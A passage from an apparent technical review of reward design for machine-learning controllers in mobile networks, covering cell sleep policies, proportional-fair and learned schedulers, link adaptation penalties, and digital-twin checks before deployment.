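Bordin and colleagues did not publish the total reward each agent earned, which would help show whether the reward or the learning was at fault. If PPO-2 earned more than DQN, the reward scores the heavy loss of throughput more highly, and DQN did less damage because it optimized the reward less thoroughly. If PPO-2 earned less, it failed to learn well. If the totals were similar, the reward gives nearly the same score to a network that lost half its throughput and one that lost less than a quarter. Running both agents on the same simulations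 and comparing their totals would show which explanation is correct.

PPO-3's results also show that the weights are a poor guide to behaviour. Its reward weighted energy twice as heavily as throughput, yet it saved less energy than PPO-2, which weighted them equally. The heavier penalties for failed users and switching may have limited its savings.

Bordin and colleagues knew that saving energy would reduce throughput, and they tried several weightings to explore the trade-off. They suggest PPO-2 for operators who put energy first, and PPO-1 or DQN for those who want to keep more throughput. An operator who picks PPO-2 from these results accepts a known loss of throughput. But nobody chose that 52.3 percent loss by setting the weights, since the same weights also produced the DQN agent, which keeps more throughput. The energy formula, by contrast, is misspecified, so the operator would know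 how much throughput it was giving up but not how much electricity it would save.

### Five threshold policies on a live network

*An Evaluation of RAN Sustainability Strategies in Production Networks* (2025) offers a point of comparison that does not use learning. Martínez-Durive, Suáres-Varela and colleagues, from the research institute IMDEA Networks and the operator Telefónica, tested five threshold policies on a live 4G network. One test area was dense, with about 5.4 antennas per square kilometre, and the other was sparse, with about 0.2. Some policies ran all day and others for 12 hours.

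The strictest all-day policy cut the energy use of capacity cells in the dense area by 34.5 percent, but the saving across the network was only 7.3 percent. Coverage cells stay on and continue to use electricity. An operator that applied the larger figure to its whole electricity bill would overestimate the saving almost fivefold. Both figures are estimates, because they depend on a model of how much energy the antennas would have used without the policy.

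More than 40 percent of the transfers away from sleeping cells went to other sites. Many simulations assume that users instead move to another carrier on the same mast. Moving to a different site may weaken the signal, and it adds load to cells that the controller's reward may not include.

Night-strict, a policy that ran only at night, also had some difficult transitions. Martínez-Durive and colleagues classed 4.2 percent of its transitions as critical and 4.0 percent as saturated. These shares are small, but a policy that acts on many cells every night would still cause such transitions regularly.

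Some cells failed to wake up. A simulator usually assumes that every wake command works, so a controller trained in one has no experience of this fault. A reward based on energy could make the problem worse, because a cell that stays off by mistake saves as much electricity as one that sleeps on purpose.

The group found that the policies still left many more cells on than demand required. Identical thresholds were too cautious for some cells and disruptive for others, so the group recommends adjusting them with machine learning and taking into account the load on neighbouring cells. According to the group's presentation, researchers had tested reinforcement learning for this task only in simulation.

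Nokia had already tried learned thresholds on a live 4G network, using Bayesian statistics instead of reinforcement learning. Maggi and colleagues tuned the thresholds separately for 57 sectors at 19 sites over four weeks. They aimed for a downlink throughput of at least 5 Mbps in 89 percent of measurements. Base stations used 11 percent less energy than in the weeks before and after, and Nokia detected no significant effect on congestion, traffic volume or the number of active users, including at neighbouring sites.

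The software never shut down a carrier in sectors that missed the target with every carrier on. In many better-served sectors, it let throughput fall until the sector just met the target. Users there got slower service, but Nokia had chosen this trade-off by setting the 5 Mbps floor in advance. The target covers only 89 percent of measurements, so the other 11 percent have no floor.

### What each switch costs

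Switching uses energy. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, a carrier that sleeps for n seconds saves

n × (active power − sleeping power) − 2 × switching energy

Each time a carrier sleeps, it switches twice, once to go to sleep and once to wake up. If it draws 50 watts less when asleep and each switch uses 100 joules, it has to sleep for more than four seconds to save energy. A reward that leaves out the switching energy would favour many short sleeps that waste electricity. Waking also takes time, during which users have less capacity.

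When cells are switched on or off, users may notice the handovers more than the operator notices the energy used in switching. *Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Energy-Efficient Base Station Cell Switching* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a simulation study from the phone and network equipment maker Samsung, compared several ways to control a base station with five cells in each of three sectors. The table gives averages over eight simulated days with different traffic. Some controllers could switch two cells per sector and others four. The planner predicts power and service for each possible action, then picks the lowest-power action that meets a service limit.

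| Controller | Power | Uncongested cells | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells on | 2,141 W | 98.0% | 86 |
| Rule, two cells switchable | 1,967 W | 98.5% | 132 |
| PPO, two cells switchable | 1,937 W | 98.9% | 126 |
| Planner, two cells switchable | 1,906 W | 99.5% | 200 |
| Rule, four cells switchable | 1,702 W | 68.7% | 460 |
| Planner, four cells switchable | 1,711 W | 98.0% | 327 |

With four switchable cells, the rule and the planner used almost the same power, but the rule left nearly a third of active cells congested. An energy figure alone would make them look equally good. In the academic simulation reported in *Energy Saving for Cell-Free Massive MIMO Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two learned controllers also used similar power, but the paper's own controller dropped significantly less traffic than the other, a DQN.

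The planner's formula includes the power needed to wake a cell, but handovers still rose to almost four times the number with all cells on. Luo and colleagues note that including this power does not necessarily reduce handovers. An operator that cares about interruptions to calls has to count them separately.

### Minimum throughput and slow users

The reward for the PPO controller in the Samsung study gave equal weight to minimum throughput and power. The controller saved 9.5 percent of energy compared with leaving all cells on, while the rule with the same two switchable cells saved 8.1 percent. The controller also had slightly fewer congested cells and fewer handovers than the rule. A reward that includes minimum throughput can therefore save energy without an obvious loss of service, at least in this simulation.

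However, Luo and colleagues measure service as the share of uncongested cells among those that transmitted data, so switching off a cell with poor throughput can raise the share. This flaw may partly explain why measured service rose from 98.0 to 98.9 percent when the PPO controller put cells to sleep. It is the same problem as missing-user bias, with cells instead of users.

Another reward, used in *Carrier Priority Control for Energy-Efficient Multi-Band Networks* (Dang, Khalifé and colleagues, 2026), a simulation by Ericsson and the French university Cnam, counts slow users directly. It subtracts 2 points if at least 5 percent of a sector's users get less than 5 Mbps, and another point if a carrier is full. It also subtracts power consumption, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Going from the highest power to the lowest therefore earns 2 points, which exactly offsets the penalty for slow users,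 so the controller cannot gain in any one step by breaking the service target to save power.

| Controller | Energy saved | Service target met |
|---|---|---|
| All carriers on | 0% | 99.80% |
| Rule-based baseline | 3.87% | 99.80% |
| Learned on/off control | 8.64% | 99.60% |
| Learned priority control | 8.98% | 99.01% |

Priority control can also steer traffic between active carriers. It saved only 0.34 percentage points more energy than on/off control but missed the service target about two and a half times as often, so an operator might reasonably prefer the simpler on/off control.

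Both learned controllers saved more than twice as much energy as the rule, but some of the extra saving probably came from having more carriers to switch. The rule switched only the 2.6 GHz carrier, whereas the learned controllers could switch three, including the 3.5 GHz carrier, which uses the most power. A rule that could switch the same carriers would be a fairer baseline.

The penalty also ignores how slow the slow users are and, above the limit, how many there are. If 4.9 percent of users have almost no throughput, there is no penalty. If a sector is bound to miss the target, the penalty is the same whether 6 or 60 percent of its users are slow, so the controller can get more reward by switching off further carriers. By contrast, Nokia's software kept all carriers on in sectors that already missed the target during its live trial. A penalty that grows with each user's shortfall would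 remove the incentive to switch off more carriers in a sector that will miss the target anyway.

### Ericsson's reward machines

An operator may accept brief lapses if average service over a longer period is good enough. An ordinary reward, which depends only on the current state, cannot tell a rare lapse from one that has gone on all day. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, a simulation by Linköping University and Ericsson Research, address this with a reward machine. It is a counter that rises when service falls short, falls when service is better than required, and forms part of the state the controller receives. One counter, d, tracks dropped packets and another, m, tracks throughput. Both run from 0 to L:

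reward = share of power saved − d/L − m/L

Suppose the packet drop rate is 3 percentage points above the limit. If L is 100, the drop counter rises by 3 and lowers the reward by 0.03 points per step until better service brings the counter down. If L is 10, the change rounds to zero, so the counter stays the same.

The simulated base station has four radio units, each with four sleep modes, and serves up to 65 users. The controller with the longer memory (L = 100) saved the largest share of power and operated close to the service limits, while the one with L = 10 was more cautious and saved less. Levina and colleagues describe the longer memory as a "violation budget" that lets the controller accept temporary violations in difficult conditions. The resulting loss of service is a chosen trade-off if the operator cares only about the average over time.

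The controller that saved the most power also changed sleep modes most often. The simulator includes the energy used in switching, so the changes seem to have saved energy overall. But the reward has no separate penalty for frequent switching or for wear on the equipment.

With this formula, the reward also differs from the goal, because the goal sets a service limit for every user but the counters average over each group of users. If 30 users need the same minimum rate and one gets nothing, the other 29 need only about 3.5 percent more than the minimum to keep the average on target. The controller could therefore let all its permitted violations fall on the same user. A counter for each user would prevent this but would make learning harder.

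The paper's general definition also gives a reward of zero once a machine reaches its final state, which here is the counter's maximum. Taken literally, this removes the penalty when service has been worst. The simulation may handle this case differently, but anyone who reuses the formula should keep the penalty in that state.

### Limits set by the operator

Operators can also state directly how much service they are willing to risk. *Policy-Guided ML for Energy Savings* (Reiss, Camps-Mur and colleagues, 2025) uses a month of records from 70 5G cells in a European city. The group's software decides every 15 minutes whether a 5G cell can sleep while 4G cells in the same sector carry its traffic at 15 Mbps per user. It uses supervised learning, so it has no reward to maximize. The group tested it on past records without switching any cells off.

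The benchmark for the software is an oracle, a calculation that finds, in hindsight, every safe opportunity to switch a cell off. The software makes an outage decision when it switches off a cell that the oracle would have kept on. The operator sets a limit on outage decisions as a share of the periods when the cell should be on. With a limit of 3 percent, the software achieved about 82 percent of the oracle's energy saving. A version with no preset limit achieved 92.6 percent of the oracle's saving but made outage decisions in 9.1 percent of the periods when the cell should have been on.

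In the test week, outage decisions slightly exceeded the two looser limits, reaching 10.5 percent under the 10 percent limit and 5.1 percent under the 5 percent limit, because traffic had changed since the group tuned the software. With the 3 percent limit, throughput during outage decisions fell short of 15 Mbps by an average of 1.75 Mbps. Reiss and colleagues conclude that users rarely got less than 10 Mbps. But that conclusion rests on an estimate of average throughput per user in a 4G cell, so users at the cell edge could have received much less.

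*A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that lets operators change the throughput target and outage limit without retraining. It achieved 63 to 96 percent of the oracle's saving, depending on the settings, but again exceeded the outage limit in several cases. Operators would need to keep checking the limits as traffic changes.

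Both versions assume that traffic moves to 4G cells in the same sector. In the live trial by Martínez-Durive and colleagues, more than 40 percent of transfers went to other sites, so the effect on service could differ from these estimates even if the software chose the right times to switch.

A service limit is most useful if it compares service with what users would have had without the energy saving. Nguyen and colleagues do this by limiting how far the requested video quality may fall below its level with every carrier on. With little training data, their controller saved 23.8 percent of the energy within the limits, while a DQN saved 15.8 percent. The DQN slightly overtook it after more training. A hand-tuned rule based on the phones' video buffers saved even more, but broke the quality limit when the phones' reports took longer to arrive. The limits all apply to averages, so they do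 not guarantee good video for any particular viewer.

### Energy and carbon

A controller that saves the most electricity does not necessarily save the most carbon, because the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour depends on which power stations are running. In the live trial, the energy saved did not track the carbon saved. Suppose one policy saves 10 megawatt-hours on a windy night, when each kilowatt-hour emits 100 grams of carbon dioxide, and another saves 8 megawatt-hours when each kilowatt-hour emits 300 grams. The first avoids 1 tonne of carbon dioxide and the second avoids 2.4 tonnes.

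Many published carbon figures ignore when the energy is saved. In their later paper, Reiss and colleagues convert all energy savings to emissions at 0.26 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. For 5,000 cells over a year, with a 5 Mbps target and a 10 percent outage limit, they estimate savings of 16.5 gigawatt-hours and 4,290 tonnes of emissions. About 70 percent of the switch-offs happen between 9 pm and 7 am, so the emissions estimate would be wrong if electricity at night is cleaner or dirtier than average. The estimate also leaves out the extra power that 4G cells use to carry the transferred traffic. The group describes its figures as upper bounds.

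A reward could instead multiply the energy saved in each period by the carbon intensity of electricity at that time. Martínez-Durive and colleagues recommend considering carbon intensity in sleep decisions, and *Intelligent Carbon Emission-aware Radio Unit Activation Control in Dense Heterogeneous Energy 6G Networks* (2026) proposes a controller that does this. Such a reward would need strong protection for users, because it encourages the controller to switch cells off when electricity is most carbon-intensive, which in some places may be during the busy evening hours.

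## Scheduling and link adaptation: average throughput against the weakest users

A tilt or sleep controller changes how much capacity a cell has. The scheduler divides that capacity among phones in every slot, a thousand or more times a second, so its reward quite directly determines which phones it serves.

### Why the highest total leaves weak users with nothing

In each slot, the scheduler assigns slices of spectrum one by one, choosing among the eligible phones. AL-Tam, Correia and Rodriguez (2020), in *Learn to Schedule (LEASCH)*, count a phone as eligible if it has data waiting and is not in the middle of a retransmission. Newer base stations can also send to several phones on the same slice by pointing a separate beam at each. The scheduler then has to find groups of phones whose beams interfere little with each other.

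Suppose a phone near the mast could receive 100 Mbps if it had the cell to itself, and a phone at the cell edge could receive 10. Each slot given to the distant phone delivers a tenth of the data that the near phone could have received. A scheduler that maximizes total throughput therefore never serves the distant phone while the near one has data waiting, even though 10 Mbps is plenty for video. In practice, the near phone's queue sometimes empties, and the distant phone gets the remaining slots. When Yuan and colleagues compared conventional schedulers in their academic simulation, the one that always picked the fastest phone had the lowest 5th-percentile data rate.

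The table compares this rule with two others, assuming that both phones always have data waiting.

| Rule | Near phone | Distant phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total throughput | 100 Mbps | 0 | 100 Mbps |
| Proportional fairness | 50 Mbps | 5 Mbps | 55 Mbps |
| Equal throughput | 9.1 Mbps | 9.1 Mbps | 18.2 Mbps |

Equalizing the two phones' rates lowers total throughput because the distant phone needs ten of every eleven slots to match the nearer one. Proportional fairness gives each phone half the slots.

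### The proportional-fair rule

*Smart Scheduling based on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cellular Networks* (2021) traces the goal of proportional fairness, maximizing the sum of the logarithms of users' throughputs, to the mathematician Frank Kelly. A scheduler can't maximize this sum over a whole hour in advance, but a short derivation turns the goal into a rule for each slot.

The base station keeps a running average T of each user's throughput. After every slot it updates the average as follows, where r is the rate the user received, or zero if the user waited, and W is the length of the averaging window in slots:

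new T = (1 − 1/W) × old T + (1/W) × r

The first term shrinks every user's average by the same proportion, whoever is served. The scheduler therefore influences only the second term, which adds r/W to the average of the user it picks. The slope of ln T is 1/T, so this raises the sum of logarithms by about r / (W × T). Since W is the same for everyone, the scheduler should serve the user with the highest r/T, the achievable rate divided by the past average.

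In the example, the averages settle at 50 and 5 Mbps, where both ratios equal 2. Real signals fluctuate, however. If the distant phone's achievable rate briefly rises from 10 to 15 Mbps, its ratio rises to 3 and it gets the slot. The rule thus tends to serve each phone when its own signal is unusually good, so a phone that gets half the slots receives more than half of its average achievable rate.

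Engineers can adjust the rule by raising the past average to a power. A power of 0 gives the highest total throughput, and a power of 1 gives proportional fairness. *Smart Scheduling* notes that the rule provably gives an optimal trade-off when there is one slice of spectrum and every phone always has data waiting. With bursty traffic or several beams per slice, a learned scheduler may make better choices.

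### Nokia's deep scheduler

*From Simulation to Practice* (Kela, Liu and Valcarce, 2024) describes a Nokia scheduler that picks a phone for each combination of slice and beam, or leaves the place empty. Its inputs for each candidate include past average throughput, the amount of data waiting, the reported signal quality and how strongly the candidate's beam would interfere with those already chosen. The group built three versions. Two fill all the slices for a beam in one calculation, one trained with PPO and the other with DSACD. The third, trained with SACD, makes a separate calculation for each slice.

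All three are meant to maximize the long-term geometric mean of users' throughputs, which is equivalent to the proportional-fair goal. But one slot involves dozens of choices, and a single score for the whole slot gives little information about which were good, so the group rewards each choice separately for DSACD and SACD. The reward for the first phone on a slice is its achievable rate divided by its past average throughput, as in the proportional-fair rule. On later beams, the reward is the change in this ratio, which can be negative if the beams interfere.

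The PPO version has a different reward. For the first beam, it is the geometric mean of throughput in that slot, rescaled and then multiplied by −1 if a search finds a phone with a better proportional-fair score. Later beams earn plus or minus a fixed amount. When the scheduler picks the wrong phone for the first beam, the multiplication penalizes it more if the geometric mean is higher. A rescaled mean of 0.8 gives a reward of −0.8, while 0.2 gives −0.2. Kela and colleagues do not examine whether this affected training, but they also trained the PPO version to imitate a proportional-fair scheduler, which would have limited any harm.

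### Raising the score by starving a user

When a reward has past throughput in the denominator, a scheduler can earn more by keeping that throughput low. Suppose phones A and B can each receive 10 Mbps whenever they are served, and the averaging window is ten slots. One scheduler alternates between them. Another serves A for 19 slots, then B for one, and repeats.

| Long-run result | Alternating | B served once in 20 slots |
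|---|---|---|
| A's throughput | 5 Mbps | 9.5 Mbps |
| B's throughput | 5 Mbps | 0.5 Mbps |
| Average reward per slot, rate / past average | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Average reward per slot, normalized | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The second scheduler earns twice the reward of the first but gives B only a tenth of the throughput. By the time B gets its slot, its running average has fallen to 0.15 Mbps, so serving it earns about 65 points, three times as much as the other 19 slots together. This reward grows exponentially with the time B has waited. If the scheduler serves B once in 50 slots, B's slot earns more than 1,700 points.

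Kela and colleagues close the loophole by dividing each reward by the highest reward available from any candidate for the same place. The best choice then always earns 1, however long the chosen phone has waited. Rewards below −1 count as −1. In the example, serving A while B's average is low now earns very little, because B was the better choice. As the last row of the table shows, the starving scheduler's reward falls from twice the alternating scheduler's reward to a tenth of it.

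The group says it normalized the reward to keep the scheduler from learning to "artificially minimize past average throughput". It reports no case of a scheduler doing this and no training run without the normalization, so it is unknown whether a Nokia scheduler would have learned to do it without this precaution.

The group's choice of a zero discount factor is also a reason to doubt it. Starving B raises the reward only later, when B is finally served, so a scheduler that ignores future rewards would gain nothing by waiting. It would pick the highest ratio each time, which is the proportional-fair rule. Normalization is still useful then because it keeps a few very large rewards from dominating the training. Anyone who reused the reward with a higher discount factor would also need normalization to block the loophole.

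### Nokia's results with full buffers

Nokia tested the schedulers on its own simulator, with 210 users spread over 21 cells. "Full buffer" means that every phone always has data waiting. The baseline is a rule-based scheduler that goes through the candidates in proportional-fair order and takes the first one that raises the total throughput on the slice. Nokia also tested a rule that tries every candidate. The table gives changes relative to the baseline.

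| Scheduler | 5th percentile | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough rule | +11.1% | +1.3% | +9.5% |
| Learned, PPO | −17.6% | +2.2% | +6.4% |
| Learned, DSACD | +46.7% | +0.2% | +13.7% |
| Learned, SACD | +20.6% | +3.1% | +15.6% |

The PPO version raised the geometric mean, which Nokia set out to maximize, but made the slowest users considerably slower. This can happen because other users' gains can outweigh the slowest users' losses in a geometric mean. Kela and colleagues suggest that the PPO version sometimes puts too many users on one slice, where their beams interfere. Its geometric mean was also lower than the thorough rule's, so at least part of the problem seems to be a learning failure.

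The other two versions, SACD and DSACD, are a better test of the goal itself because both learned it well. SACD had the higher geometric mean, but DSACD's gain at the 5th percentile was more than twice as large. An operator choosing by the stated goal would therefore pick SACD, which does less for weak users. In this case, hardware limits favour DSACD. SACD needs 144 calculations per slot, which took 288 microseconds on a server processor, compared with 27 to 45 microseconds for the versions that handle all slices at once.

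With bursty traffic, the learned schedulers' largest gains also went to users in the worst radio conditions.

Some simulated users could not receive any data, and the group replaced their zeros with ones before taking the geometric mean. As with the sum of logarithms, the result then depends on the unit, which the paper does not give. If one of the 210 users falls from 1 Mbps to nothing, the geometric mean drops by 6.4 percent when the unit is bits per second and by 3.2 percent when it is kilobits per second. When the unit is megabits per second, the mean does not change. Users who were out of reach under every scheduler affect the comparison less, but PPO's gain of 6.4 percent is small enough for the choice of unit to matter.

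Nokia also ran the trained schedulers on commercial base station hardware, but it reports only that they met the time limits and keeps the detailed results confidential. All the throughput figures come from simulation.

### Rewarding a smaller gap

Some designers write fairness directly into the reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Optimization and Control*, did this on real equipment at AT&T Labs. They put a 4G base station and four phones in a shielded room and wrapped some phones in signal-blocking bags so each had a different signal strength. The controller used measurements that arrived every minute to switch between five vendor-supplied scheduler settings, which ranged from equal data rates to maximum throughput. It did not choose individual phones.

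In one experiment, the reward was the slowest phone's throughput minus the fastest phone's. The highest possible reward is zero, which occurs whenever all four phones have the same throughput, even if it is low. If the phones get 12, 10, 8 and 2 Mbps, the reward is −10. Slowing them all to 1 Mbps raises the reward to zero, although every user is worse off.

After training, the controller earned a higher reward than the vendor's equal-rate setting, the best fixed choice. But Chen and colleagues report this result only as the reward. The gap between the fastest and slowest phones may have narrowed because the slowest sped up or because the fastest slowed down, and their chart doesn't show which. The base station's data included the throughput of the worst-served phone, so plotting it would have settled the question. The controller could not have stopped transmission altogether, since none of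 the five settings does that.

In two further experiments, the reward was the cell's total throughput, and the controller eventually beat the vendor's maximum-throughput setting. The results again include only the reward, so they don't show how the phone with the weakest signal fared.

### Jain's index

A more common ingredient is Jain's fairness index, the square of the sum of users' throughputs divided by the number of users times the sum of their squares:

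J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all n users have the same throughput and 1/n when one user has all of it. Halving everyone's throughput leaves the index unchanged, so designers usually combine it with a term for total throughput.

The index reacts weakly when a few users lose service. With nine users at 20 Mbps and one at 2 Mbps, it is 0.92, and if the tenth user gets nothing, it falls only to 0.90. In a weighted sum, a modest gain in total throughput can easily offset that drop. *Hierarchical Cooperative MARL for Joint Downlink PRB and Power Allocation* (Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward in an academic simulation in which one controller allocates spectrum and another allocates power. The full system had the largest gain in cell throughput and a modest reduction in the index. The effect on the slowest users is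 hard to judge without their throughputs.

*Smart Scheduling* describes an over-the-air test with a prototype base station and eight terminals at fixed positions. The reward adds throughput and Jain's fairness index and subtracts dropped packets. The learned scheduler and a proportional-fair one alternated every 10 milliseconds, so both faced practically identical radio conditions, and each had its own copy of the same traffic. This design makes the comparison much cleaner than a live network allows.

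With the whole carrier treated as one slice, the learned scheduler raised total throughput from 75.7 to 93.6 Mbps and dropped 13 percent fewer packets, while the index rose from 0.719 to 0.730. With five slices, the throughput gain shrank to about 9 percent because the conventional scheduler also had more precise measurements. The index fell slightly in one of the four tests.

Two of the eight terminals had more noise than signal. If the other six had shared the capacity equally and these two had received nothing, the index would have been 0.75, close to the measured values. The proportional-fair scheduler had a similar index, so the two terminals probably fared no worse under the learned scheduler. A table of each terminal's throughput would have shown whether that is right.

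The same group also tried training a scheduler over the air from scratch. Its throughput quickly overtook the proportional-fair scheduler's, but it needed 35,000 seconds, almost ten hours, to reach comparable fairness. Throughput may be the easier part of the reward to learn, because serving terminals with strong signals increases the reward immediately. On a commercial network, users with weak signals would have suffered most during those hours. The group instead trained the scheduler in a virtual environment built from recorded data before putting it on air.

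### Rewarding turns and percentiles

The scheduler by AL-Tam and colleagues keeps a waiting score for each phone. The score falls by one when the phone gets a slice and rises by one when the phone has data but is passed over. The reward is the chosen phone's data rate multiplied by the lowest waiting score and divided by the highest. In academic simulations with four phones, this scheduler beat the proportional-fair rule by 2 to 3 percent on throughput and 1 to 2 percent on Jain's index.

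This reward protects a weak phone well in a small group but less well in a large one. Suppose one phone's signal is so poor that serving it earns almost no reward, while the others are equally strong and every phone has data waiting. With four phones, giving each an equal turn earns a long-run reward of 75 percent of the strong phones' data rate, while ignoring the weak phone earns 33 percent. With 20 phones, equal turns earn 95 percent and ignoring the weak phone earns 89 percent. Equal turns still earn more reward, but a slightly imperfect learner might miss the smaller difference.

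In *SCAR* (2025), a controller adjusts the exponents in the generalized proportional-fair rule. Its reward depends on whether the spread of users' throughputs meets a fairness requirement from NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators. The check covers only the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 of the normalized throughput distribution, so the slowest users can fall outside it. In simulation, compliance improved with greater emphasis on fairness and fell with greater emphasis on throughput.

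The 5th percentile is the most direct target, but it is hard to use as a reward, so Yuan and colleagues used the substitute described earlier. They also studied how the resulting scheduler raised the percentile. In one example, three users requested between 4,400 and 36,400 bits and two requested about 95,000 each. Over the first 100 slots, the learned scheduler gave the three small requests 167 of the 300 available slices, while conventional schedulers gave them 100 to 129.

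Small requests finish quickly and leave the network free for the others. Three of the five users were done after 83 slots, compared with almost 150 under two of the conventional schedulers. But in the meantime, the two users with large requests received a quarter less data than under the best conventional scheduler, and one of them had the weakest signal in the group. They caught up later because few new users arrived. With a constant stream of small requests, a user at the cell edge downloading a large file could wait much longer.

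### The failure-rate target as a proxy

Once the scheduler has chosen a phone, link adaptation decides how many bits to send. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional method, which has two loops. The inner loop estimates SINR from the phone's latest report. The outer loop corrects the estimate, raising it a little after each success and lowering it after each failure.

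The sizes of these two steps set the failure rate. The estimate settles when the upward and downward steps balance, so with a failure rate p,

(1 − p) × step up = p × step down

For the usual target of 10 percent, the step down has to be nine times the step up. For example, a 0.1 dB increase after each success requires a 0.9 dB decrease after each failure.

Users care about how soon their data arrives, and the failure rate is only a proxy for that. Suppose a passenger on a train can receive 100 bits per transmission with a 10 percent chance of failure, or 150 bits with a 30 percent chance. The first choice meets the 10 percent target and delivers an average of 90 bits at the first attempt. The second misses the target but delivers 105. When a channel is steady and predictable, the best choice may fail much less than 10 percent of the time.

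The outer loop also needs many transmissions to settle, so it works poorly when traffic comes in bursts. A learned controller can choose a rate immediately. In Ericsson's simulations, Khosravi and colleagues' large controller raised average user throughput by 12 percent and spectral efficiency by 8 percent over the conventional method. It used the same kind of reward as the controller in the earlier Ericsson study by Demirel and colleagues.

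### Ericsson's penalty for retransmissions

That reward does not include a target failure rate. If a packet arrives on attempt n, the controller earns the spectral efficiency, calculated over the spectrum and time used by all n attempts. If attempt n fails, the controller receives a penalty of α × n, where α is the penalty weight. A packet that fails twice has therefore incurred a total penalty of 3α before the third attempt.

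The table shows how α changes the best choice for one packet. The rewards are averages and ignore discounting, and every packet that fails on the first attempt arrives on the second.

| Bits per unit of spectrum and time | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2, first attempt always fails | **3.1** | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 3.0, first attempt fails one time in ten | 2.85 | **2.8** | 2.65 |
| 2.7, never fails | 2.7 | 2.7 | **2.7** |

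Without a penalty, the best choice is the overloading described earlier, which does use the spectrum more efficiently. But the reward leaves out the time the packet waits for the phone to report a failure and for the base station to resend it.

Demirel and colleagues trained controllers with these three values of α and tested them in five simulated settings. The controller with no penalty had the highest spectral efficiency in all five. In the test with a single user, however, its throughput was lower than the conventional method's, while the α = 0.5 controller's was modestly higher. With fast-moving users, the controller with no penalty improved spectral efficiency by 40 percent over the baseline, and the α = 2 controller improved it by about 15 percent.

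A fixed penalty weighs more heavily on users with weak signals, because their successful transmissions bring smaller rewards. Suppose a user near the mast can choose between 4 units with a 20 percent chance of failure and 3 units with none. At α = 0.5, the first choice has the higher expected reward, 3.5 against 3. A user at the cell edge with a tenth of the capacity chooses between 0.4 and 0.3 units at the same failure rates. For this user the safe choice is better, 0.3 against 0.26, because the penalty for a failure is larger than the reward for a success.

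This kind of caution may help distant users, who otherwise lose time to retransmissions. In the single-user test, the controller with α = 0.5 chose slightly lower rates than the conventional method far from the mast, needed fewer retransmissions and delivered 2 to 5.5 percent more throughput at every distance from 40 to 1,250 metres. This is one of the few results in link adaptation broken down by distance, unlike the published figures from live trials such as T-Mobile's. But the test had only one cell, so it omits interference from neighbouring cells, which causes much of the difficulty at a real cell edge.

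### Penalties that adjust themselves

Other groups have encountered the same problem. *From Simulation to Reality* (2026) divides the reward for a delivered packet by the number of retransmissions and subtracts a growing penalty for failures, to discourage the controller from always choosing high rates. *ARIADNE* (2026) rewards only data that arrives, so a failed transmission earns nothing. According to the paper, this may not be enough to prevent persistently aggressive choices, so it adds a per-user penalty that grows while the user's cumulative failure rate is above a target and is otherwise zero.

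Giving each user a separate penalty prevents an average across users from hiding one user's failures. But a cumulative failure rate responds slowly to new failures. If the rate covers a whole session, a user with 50 failures in 1,000 transmissions could have 55 more in a row before the rate passed 10 percent and the penalty began to grow. Such a run of failures might occur when someone walks from the street into a basement.

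*LOLLA* (2026) treats the failure target as a constraint. A successful transmission earns its throughput, a failed one receives a penalty of λ, and training adjusts λ according to whether failures exceed the target. The designer no longer has to guess a penalty weight but does have to choose the target, so the old proxy remains as a constraint.

The criterion used to compare penalties also affects which one looks best. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) compares four penalty weights, with a digital twin predicting the channel. As in Ericsson's study, the controller without a penalty had the highest spectral efficiency but more failures. The 2026 study rates 0.1 as the best weight because that setting combined high spectral efficiency with a failure rate consistently below 10 percent. Demirel and colleagues chose their penalty by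 throughput, without constraining the failure rate. An operator who judged both controllers by the 10 percent target could reject one that delivers data faster.

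## Constraints, safe baselines and checks before deployment

A learned controller can harm users because its reward is wrong, because it learned from too little data, or because its simulator differs from the real network. Engineers have safeguards against all three problems, but a wrong reward is the hardest to catch because several of the safeguards use that same reward to judge the controller.

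### Training in a digital twin

A controller can make its early mistakes in a digital twin without affecting customers. Engineers can catch learning failures there, along with crude reward faults, such as a reward that leads the controller to switch off every cell. The twin also tracks users who have no service, so engineers can count them even if the reward leaves them out.

Training in a twin cannot reveal errors in the twin's physics. Suppose its RSRP predictions are off by 0.8 decibels in 990 map squares and by 20 decibels in ten squares behind a hill. The average error is only about 1 decibel, but the controller could open a coverage hole behind the hill without losing any simulated reward. Lu and colleagues warn that a twin can match individual channel and traffic statistics and still give misleading evaluations of policies. They recommend testing whether a twin is accurate enough for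 the specific control task.

Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks*, review two remedies for a digital twin's errors. Engineers can calibrate the twin with real measurements, or they can allow for its remaining errors during training. One way to do the latter is prediction-powered inference, which uses a few real results to correct many simulated ones. In a simplified example, a twin predicts an average gain of 12 percent over 1,000 cases, but engineers measure 50 of them and find that it overestimates the gain there by an average of 4 percentage points. Subtracting that error gives a corrected estimate of 8 percent. If none of the 50 measured cases lies behind a hill, the correction won't help there.

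Neither remedy changes the reward. If the reward has a loophole that also exists in the real network, a more accurate digital twin makes the controller's exploit more likely to work after deployment.

### Small, reversible steps

Tilt controllers often move an antenna one degree at a time, which limits the harm from any single mistake and gives engineers a chance to measure the result. But the effect of the first steps does not reliably predict the effect of later ones. With the 10-degree beam described earlier, a phone 2 degrees below the horizontal loses 0.12 decibels when the tilt goes from 2 to 3 degrees, and 1.32 decibels when it goes from 7 to 8 degrees.

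Small losses can also add up. If engineers undo any step that lowers cell-edge throughput by more than 3 percent, ten steps that each lower it by 2 percent will all pass, and together they lower it by 18 percent. Comparing each step with the original setting would reveal the total loss, although traffic may also have changed by then.

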